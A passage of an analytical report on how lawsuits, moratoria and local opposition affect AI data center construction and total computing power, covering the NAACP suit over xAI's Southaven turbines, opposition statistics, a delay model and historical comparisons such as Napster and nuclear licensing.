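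The ruling probably helps data centers most with power and other infrastructure. Suppose a company needs federal approval for a gas pipeline to a power plant that will supply a data center. Opponents might once have argued that the agency had to study the data center's water use too. After *Seven County*, the agency can answer that the data center is a separate project, and a court will usually accept that if the agency gives a reasonable explanation.

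Kavanaugh also wrote that a court need not cancel an approval because of a flaw in the review, unless there is reason to think the agency would have decided differently with a better study. This could matter more to the pace of construction than the limits on what agencies must study, because opponents who prove a flaw may no longer get a delay.

*Seven County* has not made federal approvals safe from challenge. The Townsite stay came 15 months after the ruling, and deference does little to help an agency that studied a solar project and then approved a data center. The ruling also interprets only the federal statute, so state judges in Minnesota and California, who apply their own states' review laws, can be stricter.

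### How long it takes to repeat a review

Opponents who win one of these cases usually get only a new review. At the federal level that should take up to a year or two, depending on the type of study, but agencies can work much faster. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures for some energy projects, with targets of about 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 days for an impact statement. These procedures could speed up some of the power supply for data centers, though they weren't written for data centers themselves. But a study written in two weeks may contain more errors for opponents to point out.

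The repeated review is often shorter than the court case that precedes it. Chilean regulators approved a $200 million Google data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, in early 2020. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the regulators had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer that would supply the cooling water. That September, more than four years after the original approval, Google said it would start the process again with an air-cooled design, which answered the main objection.

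These cases can end sooner if the government concedes early. In July 2025 British ministers approved a 90-megawatt data center near Iver, west of London, after the local council had refused it. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the approval in court. In January 2026 the government conceded that the approval should not stand, because ministers had relied on measures to limit the climate effects without making sure that the developer would carry them out. When ministers reconsider the application, they can approve the same data center and make the measures binding.

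Some companies abandon projects before opponents win in court. In February 2015, Apple announced two data centers, in Athenry, Ireland, and Viborg, Denmark, at a combined cost of €1.7 billion. Objectors challenged the Irish one in court. The High Court ruled against them in October 2017, but they sought a further appeal, and in May 2018 Apple abandoned the site because it was not prepared to wait any longer. The Danish data center went ahead.

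### The turbines that power Colossus 2

None of these sites was running AI models when opponents won, but *NAACP v. xAI* involves a data center that was already running them. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, runs a cluster called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and generates power for it with trailer-mounted gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI operates the turbines through a subsidiary, MZX Tech, and has no air permit for them.

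Before opponents bring a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act, they must warn the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then wait 60 days, which gives officials time to act themselves. Lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sent their warning on February 13, 2026, and sued in federal court on April 14.

They alleged that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines, capable of generating 495 megawatts, between August and December 2025. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Earthjustice, which together with the Southern Environmental Law Center represents the NAACP, says the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year. These estimates assume full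 use, so actual emissions may be lower.

The NAACP wants Judge Debra Brown to stop the turbines until they have permits and to make xAI install the best available pollution controls. It also wants civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would go to the US Treasury. A year-long violation would cost at most about $45 million. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. That is about 2% of what Nvidia's chief executive says a one-gigawatt AI data center costs, so an order to stop the turbines is a much bigger threat to xAI than the penalties.

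### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

A company that wants to build a large source of air pollution normally has to go through these steps before it starts:

1. It estimates the most that the plant could emit in a year. For a plant of this kind, the rules for new major sources generally apply from 250 tons of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides.
2. It applies to the state regulator, shows that the plant will not push the local air above federal limits, and proposes the best available pollution controls.
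3. The regulator takes comments from the public. The law gives it up to a year to decide on a complete application.
4. If it grants the permit, the company can build, within the limits that the permit sets.

By the NAACP's estimate, the 27 turbines could emit nearly seven times the threshold. Skipping these steps let xAI start generating power right away.

In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because they were mobile and each would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The department was relying on an exemption for engines that people move from job to job.

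The NAACP's lawyers argue that this exemption covers only much smaller machines. They also argue that a turbine on a trailer can count as stationary if it cannot drive itself (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). The EPA seems to agree with them about the permits. According to Earthjustice, the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they operate, and drone footage showed turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks later.

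On October 30, 2026, Brown accepted the NAACP's reading and refused to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, which adopts the federal rules. According to Stan, she found that the state regulator had told xAI its view, but she did not consider herself bound by it.

The court has not decided whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The NAACP still has to prove its facts, such as how much the turbines can emit. But xAI has lost its main defense, at least before this judge. The regulator's letter may still lower any penalties, because judges consider a company's good faith when they set the amount.

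A state agency's written approval did not protect xAI from the NAACP's suit, which is relevant to other companies relying on similar approvals. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out that nearly every major federal environmental law lets citizens sue, so the case has implications well beyond air pollution.

### The government's attempt to end the suit

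The Justice Department joined the dispute in June 2026, as it later did in the New York Times case against OpenAI. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, it asked to enter the case as a plaintiff and then to have the case dismissed. It argued that the government can end a suit that private citizens bring under the Clean Air Act because enforcing federal law is the government's job.

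It also argued that national security depended on the turbines. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said that Grok had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the conflict with Iran. He warned that limits on xAI's energy or spare computing capacity could make such tools less useful. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

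On October 19, Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the lawsuit. According to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026), she wrote that Congress meant citizens to be able to sue when officials choose not to. Officials can block a citizen suit by suing first and pursuing their case diligently, but neither the EPA nor Mississippi had done that. Brown considered the national security argument irrelevant to whether the government had the power to dismiss the case.

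Four days later, the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case cannot continue over the government's objection. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, describes the claim as largely the argument she had just rejected. The government may intend the claim for a higher court.

xAI had made a broader argument, that only the executive branch may enforce federal law and so the Clean Air Act's citizen suits are unconstitutional. Other companies had tried this before, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two such cases in 2025, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. Brown rejected it in her October 30 ruling. She reasoned that citizens who sue over harm to themselves are acting for themselves and not using the government's power.

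If the government wins this dispute on appeal, any administration that wants more data centers could end citizen suits against their power plants, and perhaps suits under other environmental laws. Opponents would then have to rely mostly on state law and on challenges to approvals.

### The injunction request

The NAACP asked the court to act before trial by requesting a preliminary injunction on May 6 (*Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The court had planned a hearing for August 24 but postponed it, according to Webull. When Moltzen reported on October 24, more than five months after the request, Brown had not ruled on it. Her decision on October 30 did not grant it.

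Part of the delay came from an early appeal. At a telephone conference in August, Brown said she intended to refuse the government's request to dismiss. Without waiting for a written ruling, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, and asked it to pause the whole case.

xAI supported the request for a pause in a brief on October 12, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes. The company warned that if Brown granted the injunction, Grok "would effectively cease to function" and xAI would lose billions of dollars. It added that its Southaven facilities also support other companies' frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

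If that is right, an order against one company's turbines could take computing power from three frontier developers at once. But the company had a strong incentive to make the damage sound severe, and its statements about Claude and Gemini do not show how much Anthropic or Google depends on the site. Either could have spare capacity elsewhere.

The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case. Brown later called the appeal premature, because her remarks in August were not a ruling. The refusal does not show how the Fifth Circuit would treat an injunction from Brown. A party can appeal an injunction immediately, and the Fifth Circuit could suspend it during the appeal.

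The test for a preliminary injunction is much like the one in *eBay*, except that the NAACP has to show only that it is likely to win. The October 30 ruling makes that easier to show. The other parts are harder to predict. As evidence of harm, the NAACP cites health risks to people nearby. xAI answers that the area meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that its monitoring shows no violations.

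National security could still matter, even though Brown set it aside earlier, because a judge considering an injunction has to weigh the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 2008, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the possible harm to whales, even if environmental groups were right about the law. xAI's case is weaker than the Navy's because it is a private company that also sells Grok to the public. Brown could also order something short of a shutdown, such as better filters, a cap on how many turbines run at once, or a deadline that gives xAI time to find other power.

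### More turbines during the case, then fewer

The plant grew quickly while the parties argued. The counts below come from court filings and from reporters, and they don't always use the same cutoff dates:

| Date | Temporary turbines | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | xAI begins running the plant |
| December 2025 | 27 | The number in the NAACP's complaint |
| Early May 2026 | 33 | The NAACP asks for an injunction |
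| Later in May 2026 | 46 | The state says xAI need not report new turbines |
| June 2026 | 57 | The Justice Department asks to end the case |
| July 2026 | 69 | The state sets a schedule for removing them |
| October 12, 2026 | 69, minus "nearly a dozen" that xAI had removed | xAI supports a pause in the Fifth Circuit |

The number of turbines more than doubled between the complaint and the end of July. If the later ones are about as large as the first 27, all 69 together could generate almost 1.3 gigawatts. So far xAI has kept adding power despite the suit, without waiting to see whether a court would issue an injunction.

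Some turbines have stopped, but not because of a court order. On July 30 xAI and the state regulator agreed on dates for retiring all 69, from August 18, 2026, to July 14, 2027. The state had originally exempted the turbines on condition that each would run for less than 12 months, but the agreement lets 13 stay longer, three of them by up to five months, Rozier reports. Environmental groups complained that the deal allows another year of illegal pollution, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

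The suit may still have influenced the schedule, since xAI has reason to show a judge that its turbines really are temporary. But the first 18 turbines were supposed to leave around August 2026 anyway, and xAI had already planned to replace them. It asked for more time because supply chain problems had delayed the permanent turbines. The court has not yet delayed anything at Southaven.

### What a win would change

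xAI is building a permanent 1.2-gigawatt power plant at Southaven with 41 turbines. Mississippi granted it an air permit in March 2026, so a ruling that the temporary turbines were illegal would not by itself stop the permanent ones.

The permanent plant should also be much cleaner for its size. According to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, xAI estimated in its application that the plant would emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollution a year, or about 1.1 tons per megawatt. The NAACP's estimate for the first 27 temporary turbines is about 3.4 tons per megawatt of nitrogen oxides alone. The comparison is rough because the figures come from opposing sides and cover different pollutants. But if xAI completes the switch, the neighbors will breathe less pollution for each unit of power, and xAI will have about as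 much electricity as before. The Clean Air Act is supposed to produce that result, which would satisfy many of the people who complained about the turbines but disappoint anyone who supported the suit in order to slow AI.

How much computing power the NAACP could take from xAI depends on when the court acts. An injunction in the summer of 2026 would have come while the company relied on dozens of temporary turbines and was still waiting for permanent ones. Each month without an order lets xAI replace more of the temporary ones, and the last should be gone by July 2027. At the median pace for federal civil cases, a trial would begin in early 2029, so unless Brown grants a preliminary injunction first, it would probably decide only the penalties.

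The permit for the permanent plant could become the more important target. The NAACP and two local groups appealed that permit on April 9, five days before the NAACP sued over the temporary turbines, according to NAACP (2026). They argue that the permit violates the law and endangers people in north Mississippi and south Memphis. Like the developers at Pine Island and Townsite, xAI has an official approval that opponents say officials should not have given. If the appeal succeeds, the state would normally have to reconsider the permit and could issue a stricter one, for example with tighter pollution limits. xAI would lose power only if it had to switch off the turbines while the state reconsidered the permit, or if it could not meet the new limits with all 41 running.

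## Whether stopping individual sites slows total computing power

A court that closes one data center reduces total computing power only if developers can't replace the loss elsewhere. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that opposition affected 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months.

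### What the $130 billion measures

10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, runs Data Center Watch and sells its detailed findings. Its researchers look for opposition of every kind in local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They call a project blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and delayed if opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. A delay of a few months adds as much to the total as the permanent refusal of an equally expensive project.

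Data Center Watch's first full report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers the period to March 2025. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked, and the rest was delayed. A single project near Phoenix, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024, made up $14 billion of the blocked total. Three months later Tract announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby location as a separate project, so the first one still counts as blocked.

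The dollar values are also for planned projects, some of which would have failed anyway for lack of a tenant, money or electricity. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays on opposition alone is an oversimplification.

A narrower count by the climate company Relae includes only cancellations. Community opposition stopped 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

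### Lawsuits, moratoria and ballot measures

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of this is due to lawsuits. By a rough count, the project descriptions in Data Center Watch's first report mention lawsuits against two of the 16 projects. These are the Prince William Digital Gateway and an Amazon site in Warrenton, Virginia, that a court order had stalled for at least a year. Together they account for about 38% of the money, because the Digital Gateway alone accounted for $24.7 billion. Since that share depends on one project, it is weak evidence about 2026.

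Most of the other projects failed or stalled at the zoning stage. Developers also continue to abandon projects without a court case. Fortune (2026) reports that one developer dropped a 250-megawatt campus in North Carolina after protests and changes to the zoning rules.

Local governments are increasingly adopting moratoria (temporary bans) on new data centers before anyone proposes building one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. New York has adopted the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centers. By August 2026, Texas had paused about 1,800 projects while officials audited their effects, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

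On November 3, 2026, voters sided with restricting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped data centers.

None of these restrictions requires a lawsuit, but the threat of one makes them more effective. A developer that wins over a hostile council may still have to defend the approval in court for years. Officials who expect a challenge have reason to ask for more studies before approving a project. A developer that has spent little on the site may prefer to leave. Stratcap Digital Infrastructure, a data center company, has warned investors that "community opposition, litigation or permitting delays" could slow or kill its projects, according to Intelligize's *Data Centers Generate AI—and Risk—for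 Issuers*. A count of filed lawsuits leaves out projects that developers abandon because of the threat of a lawsuit.

Developers also sue to overturn local bans on data centers, and these suits would speed up construction if they succeed. Hill County, Texas, rescinded a one-year ban after a developer sued. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters backed a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts, and nine days later the real estate company Prologis sued the city. Prologis has planned a 250-megawatt site there and argues that the ban can't apply to a project that already has permits and is substantially built. Other developers argue in federal court that moratoria deny them due process (Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*).

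### How much is being built

Comparing the blocked and delayed projects with construction requires converting dollars to power. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for chips and other computing equipment. At that price, $130 billion would pay for 3 gigawatts. But some announced prices probably leave out the chips. One project on Data Center Watch's list was priced at $3 billion for 300 megawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $130 billion would pay for 13 gigawatts.

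More than 23 gigawatts were under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States, according to Arnold, an analyst at BloombergNEF. Most of the projects that opponents stop are not yet under construction, so comparing them with this total exaggerates opponents' power. Cancellations usually come while a developer is still acquiring land or seeking zoning approval, and nothing had been built in the 2026 cases that Uptime Institute (2026) describes.

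It is fairer to compare the 75 projects with total planned capacity. Developers have announced about 190 gigawatts since 2024, according to a count by the energy research firm Currence reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). The 75 projects would make up between 2% and 7% of that. Outright cancellations are smaller still, at least 4.7 gigawatts in all of 2025 (CRE Daily, *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*).

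Total computing power rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown but can't distinguish them from chance or from a lull between generations of chips.

Opposition could still reduce total computing power despite this growth. A project that lost its zoning vote in early 2026 might not have opened until 2028, so any effect on the total would appear later.

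### Shortages of power, equipment and chips

Data centers run late for many reasons besides opposition. Currence reports that more than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 missed its completion date, and it expects 30% to 50% of the large-scale capacity planned for 2026 to be late. It cites limited power, construction problems and unreliable schedules. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a similar estimate from another firm, Sightline Climate, in February.

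Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, think such estimates are far too high because they rely on press releases taken at face value. All three work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks sites by satellite and sells competing forecasts. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that others build and rent out.

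Both sides in this dispute describe shortages that last longer than most lawsuits. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a new grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Some major makers of electrical equipment have sold out of their main products for the next three to four years, and gas turbines also take years to arrive. Repeating an environmental review should take less time than these waits, so a developer waiting for a transformer may lose no time to it.

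Shortages also limit how much a lawsuit reduces total computing power. If a canceled project had ordered transformers, the manufacturer gives its place in the queue to the next buyer. Its chips can also go to another site. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing power was in short supply and that the price of renting chips had risen about 30% that year. As long as chips are the scarcest input, stopping one site mostly changes where they go. But if sites with electricity become scarcer, each site that opponents stop will leave chips in storage.

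Legal obstacles can still be decisive for a particular site. Oracle and the developer STACK planned two gas plants at the campus they are building in southern New Mexico for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. The plan gave each plant an emissions limit just under 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months.

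In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed much cleaner fuel cells. But the fuel cells also need gas from an unbuilt pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, environmental groups intervened, and in May federal regulators began a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus's first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Permit rules, the unbuilt pipeline and organized opponents caused the delay without a court ruling, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

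### Where developers go instead

Large developers buy land in several places so that they can still build if they lose some sites. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, they increasingly withdraw proposals before officials vote because opponents elsewhere could cite a public rejection. They then try a friendlier county, change the design, or choose land that needs fewer approvals. In Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a proposal for a data center of up to 195,000 square feet in November 2024. Three months later it proposed one of 65,000 square feet, a third of the original maximum, on a part of the same property that needed no rezoning.

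Moving to another state has been easy so far because many bans cover places where developers had planned to build little. Maine nearly banned large data centers in April 2026, before the governor vetoed the bill, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. The pause in Texas is more serious because far more developers want to build there. Even so, most of the projects proposed in Texas could never have been built. By April, the state's main grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand.

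Developers may find it harder to find places that welcome data centers. Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states, and restrictions can spread to neighboring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Developers can build abroad, where about a quarter of construction was taking place in 2025, but they may need American permission to export the chips. Data Center Watch is recording similar opposition campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

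Some developers generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Sites that rely wholly or partly on their own power make up fewer than 10% of those in Currence's count but nearly half of the announced capacity. But a gas plant needs an air permit, which is another approval that opponents can challenge, as xAI has found at Southaven.

Moving to another site also takes time. Opening a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, though the largest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). A developer that already owns a second site with power might lose a few months, while one that has to start again could lose years.

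### How far late sites set back the total

To illustrate how delays at individual sites affect total computing power, suppose the world's computing capacity doubles every year and a tenth of new capacity always arrives a year late.

1. Without delays, capacity would be 100 units today. It would have been 50 a year ago, so developers would have added 50 units during the year.
2. A tenth of those 50 units, or 5, has not arrived. The units that were late last year have arrived by now.
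3. Capacity is therefore 95 units, which is 5% lower than it would have been.
4. When capacity doubles every year, growing from 95 to 100 takes log₂(100/95) = 0.074 years, or about 27 days.

The 27-day delay does not grow from year to year. Each year's delayed capacity comes online while the next year's is delayed, so total computing power keeps doubling but stays 27 days behind where it would otherwise be.

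The same method gives these setbacks for other shares and delays:

| Share of new capacity affected | Six months late | One year late | Two years late | Never built or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 days | 5 days | 8 days | 11 days |
| 10% | 16 days | 27 days | 41 days | 55 days |
| 25% | 40 days | 70 days | 109 days | 151 days |

Opponents would have to delay nearly 60% of all new capacity by a year to set the total back by six months. Faster growth shortens the setback slightly. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it recently did, the original example would leave the total 6% lower but only 24 days behind.

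The table also assumes that the chips meant for a late site sit idle. If half of them went to other buildings, a 10% share would have the effect of a 5% share, and the setback would fall from 27 days to 13.

SemiAnalysis's revisions suggest that the real setback might be between 5 and 27 days, if its forecasts for the end of 2026 moved only downward, by 1% to 5%, and computing power doubles every year. That range covers all causes of delay, not just lawsuits. The share could be larger for sites due in 2028, which are seeking approval now that opposition is stronger.

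Even this small a shortfall might not affect frontier developers. The five with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the total falls slightly short, they can outbid other users. That gets harder as their share grows, and Epoch AI thinks that within a few years OpenAI and Anthropic could be using so much of the supply that their computing power can grow only as fast as the total.

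### Why one very large site can matter more

A few enormous sites matter much more than the average one. Training runs are easiest on one campus because the chips have to work closely together. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for measuring AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 3% of the world's working supply but perhaps half of what Anthropic used. Closing the campus would have set the world total back by less than two weeks, but Anthropic might have had to postpone its next model or stop serving some customers.

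A delayed site also falls behind the largest sites in computing power. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a campus that would have been the largest if it had opened on time, but opened a year late, would have less than a third of the computing power of the largest site at that point.

The five largest sites Epoch AI tracks would together have about 9.1 gigawatts of power capacity by 2028 if built to their planned size (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026)). At least two, the Stargate campus in New Mexico and xAI's Colossus 2, have met serious legal opposition. The NAACP wants to stop the turbines at Colossus 2. A group that wanted to slow frontier AI would gain more from a long delay at one of these five sites than from blocking dozens of speculative projects.

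Even then, the developer could split a training run between campuses, which is technically harder, or rent from a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's older Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

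## When lawsuits slowed earlier technologies, and when they did not

Frontier developers have so far found replacements for most of what lawsuits threatened to take from them. The makers of some earlier technologies could not. The cases below differ in what the court ordered, how long the delay lasted and whether the technology survived it:

| Technology | Court order | Delay | What happened next |
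|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, a music-sharing service | Injunction in March 2001, and an order in July 2001 to keep file transfers off | Permanent | The company went bankrupt in 2002, while file sharing grew |
| US nuclear plants | Ruling in July 1971 that the regulator's environmental rules were unlawful | Many months, though licensing had stalled before the ruling | Licensing resumed, and orders for reactors peaked in 1973 |
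| Genetically modified alfalfa | Ban on new planting from March 2007 | Three years and ten months | Officials approved it again in January 2011 |
| Engineered frost-resisting bacteria | Preliminary injunction in May 1984 | About three years, partly for other reasons | Scientists ran the test in April 1987, but nobody ever sold the product |
| Sony's Betamax video recorder | None took effect | None | Millions of households bought recorders during the case |
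| Google Books | None against scanning; a judge rejected the settlement in March 2011 | None to scanning | The search service won in court, but a planned full-text library never opened |

### Napster closed and file sharing grew

Napster started in June 1999 and let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers held the index showing who had which song. Record companies sued that December. Less than eight months later, on July 26, 2000, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel granted a preliminary injunction against Napster. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction two days later and, in February 2001, told Patel to narrow it (*A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*).

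The narrower injunction dates from March 5, 2001, according to the compliance report that Napster (2001) filed a week later. It required the record companies to list each song and at least one file containing it. Napster then had to search its index and block those files. Users got around the filter by misspelling titles. In July Napster switched off file transfers to install a filter that recognized the sound itself, and Patel ordered it to keep transfers off until it could block the listed songs almost perfectly. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal, but the free service never came back. The court upheld the order in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002).

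Napster's users had already left for rival networks. People downloaded 2.79 billion files through Napster in February 2001, its busiest month. In August they downloaded 3.05 billion through the four largest rivals, according to idobi's *Music Downloading Rises In August, Topping Napster*. The number of Americans using those alternatives at home rose from 1.2 million in March to 6.9 million in August (ClickZ's *Net Users Finding P2P Music Alternatives*).

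Several of the new networks had no central index, so a judge could not shut them down by switching off one server. The record companies instead sued the firms behind the software. They won against Grokster in the Supreme Court in 2005 and got an injunction against LimeWire in 2010. People still share files through BitTorrent, a set of technical rules with no company for a court to close. But the lawsuits did help decide who would earn money from digital music. Apple opened its licensed iTunes store in April 2003 and sold ten billion downloads in seven years. Mass Law Blog's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012) argues that Napster's defeat cleared the way for the store.

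### One ruling that reached every nuclear plant

In 1970 Baltimore Gas and Electric was building two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay. Its construction permit had been issued before NEPA, the main federal environmental review law, took effect. That November, opponents asked a court to make the Atomic Energy Commission require the utility to show why construction should not stop until the commission had completed a full environmental review, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1971). They also challenged the commission's rules for applying NEPA to all reactors.

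The D.C. Circuit decided both cases on July 23, 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. It found the commission's rules unlawful but did not halt work at Calvert Cliffs. Under those rules, licensing boards could ignore any environmental question that nobody raised, and the commission could rely on other agencies' word that a plant met their standards. The court required the commission to weigh the environmental harm from each plant itself.

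The commission's chairman, James Schlesinger, announced in August that it would not appeal and would rewrite its rules (American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*). Every commercial reactor in the country needed a license from the commission, so the ruling affected all of them. At the start of 1972, applications were waiting for 97 reactors with a combined capacity of about 87 gigawatts. The commission had issued no construction permit or full-power license in about a year, and it called the ruling a principal cause (American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*).

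The ruling seems to have been only part of the cause, because a year without licenses, counted back from January 1972, began about six months before the court ruled. The commission was already struggling to apply a statute that had taken effect in January 1970. In June 1972 Congress let it issue temporary operating licenses, and the Calvert Cliffs reactors began commercial operation in 1975 and 1977. Utilities remained interested in nuclear power, ordering about 20 reactors in 1971, nearly 40 in 1972 and slightly more in 1973.

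Reactors finished in the 1980s took much longer to build than earlier ones and cost several times as much. People still disagree about how much of this was due to opponents and regulators. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that regulators kept changing safety rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and pay interest on unfinished plants. At 12% interest, a year's delay adds $120 million to the cost of a plant on which the owner has already spent $1 billion.

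But electricity demand also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave regulators good reason to demand changes. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. In 2020 Eash-Gates and colleagues traced over half of the increase in the cost of American plants from 1976 to 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and the supervision of workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Their analysis concerns regulation and construction, and does not show what either would have cost without lawsuits. Litigation probably caused some of the delay after 1971, but nobody has a reliable figure for its share of the later costs.

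### A crop and a bacterium

Monsanto and a partner engineered alfalfa to survive the weedkiller Roundup. The Department of Agriculture approved the crop in June 2005 after a short environmental assessment. Growers of conventional seed sued in February 2006, fearing that the new alfalfa would cross with theirs. A year later Judge Charles Breyer held that the department should have written a full environmental impact statement. He canceled the approval and barred new planting after March 30, 2007. Farmers could keep the roughly 220,000 acres they had already planted.

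In June 2010 the Supreme Court overturned the planting ban by seven votes to one. It held that Breyer should not have stopped the department from allowing limited planting while it wrote the statement. But Monsanto had not appealed the cancellation of the approval, so selling and planting the seed remained illegal. Farmers had to wait for the department to finish the statement, which took until January 2011, when it approved the crop again without restrictions.

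A lawsuit over sugar beets with the same trait ended differently. In 2009 another judge found the same fault in their approval, but by 2010 the engineered beets made up about 95% of the American crop. The judge canceled the approval that August but let farmers harvest what they had planted. The department let farmers plant them again, with conditions, in February 2011, in time for spring. By contrast, engineered alfalfa had covered only about 1% of the country's alfalfa land when Breyer ruled. The comparison supports Wilf-Townsend's argument that courts find it harder to stop a technology once an industry relies on it.

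The first outdoor test of engineered bacteria faced a similar lawsuit. Two scientists at the University of California, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, removed the gene that lets some bacteria help frost form on leaves, and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on a small plot of potatoes. The National Institutes of Health approved the test in 1983 without writing an environmental assessment. Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology, sued through his group, the Foundation on Economic Trends.

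Judge John Sirica blocked the test in May 1984, shortly before it was due to begin. He also barred the institutes from approving any other outdoor release of engineered organisms. In February 1985, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, an appeals court lifted the wider ban but kept the test blocked until the institutes had assessed it properly.

Lindow finally ran the test in April 1987. The lawsuit caused only some of that delay. The Environmental Protection Agency had also begun to regulate such bacteria as pesticides, and local residents opposed the proposed sites. Biotechnology lost much less time than this project did. One company planted engineered tobacco outdoors in 1986, and American farmers were growing engineered crops commercially by the mid-1990s.

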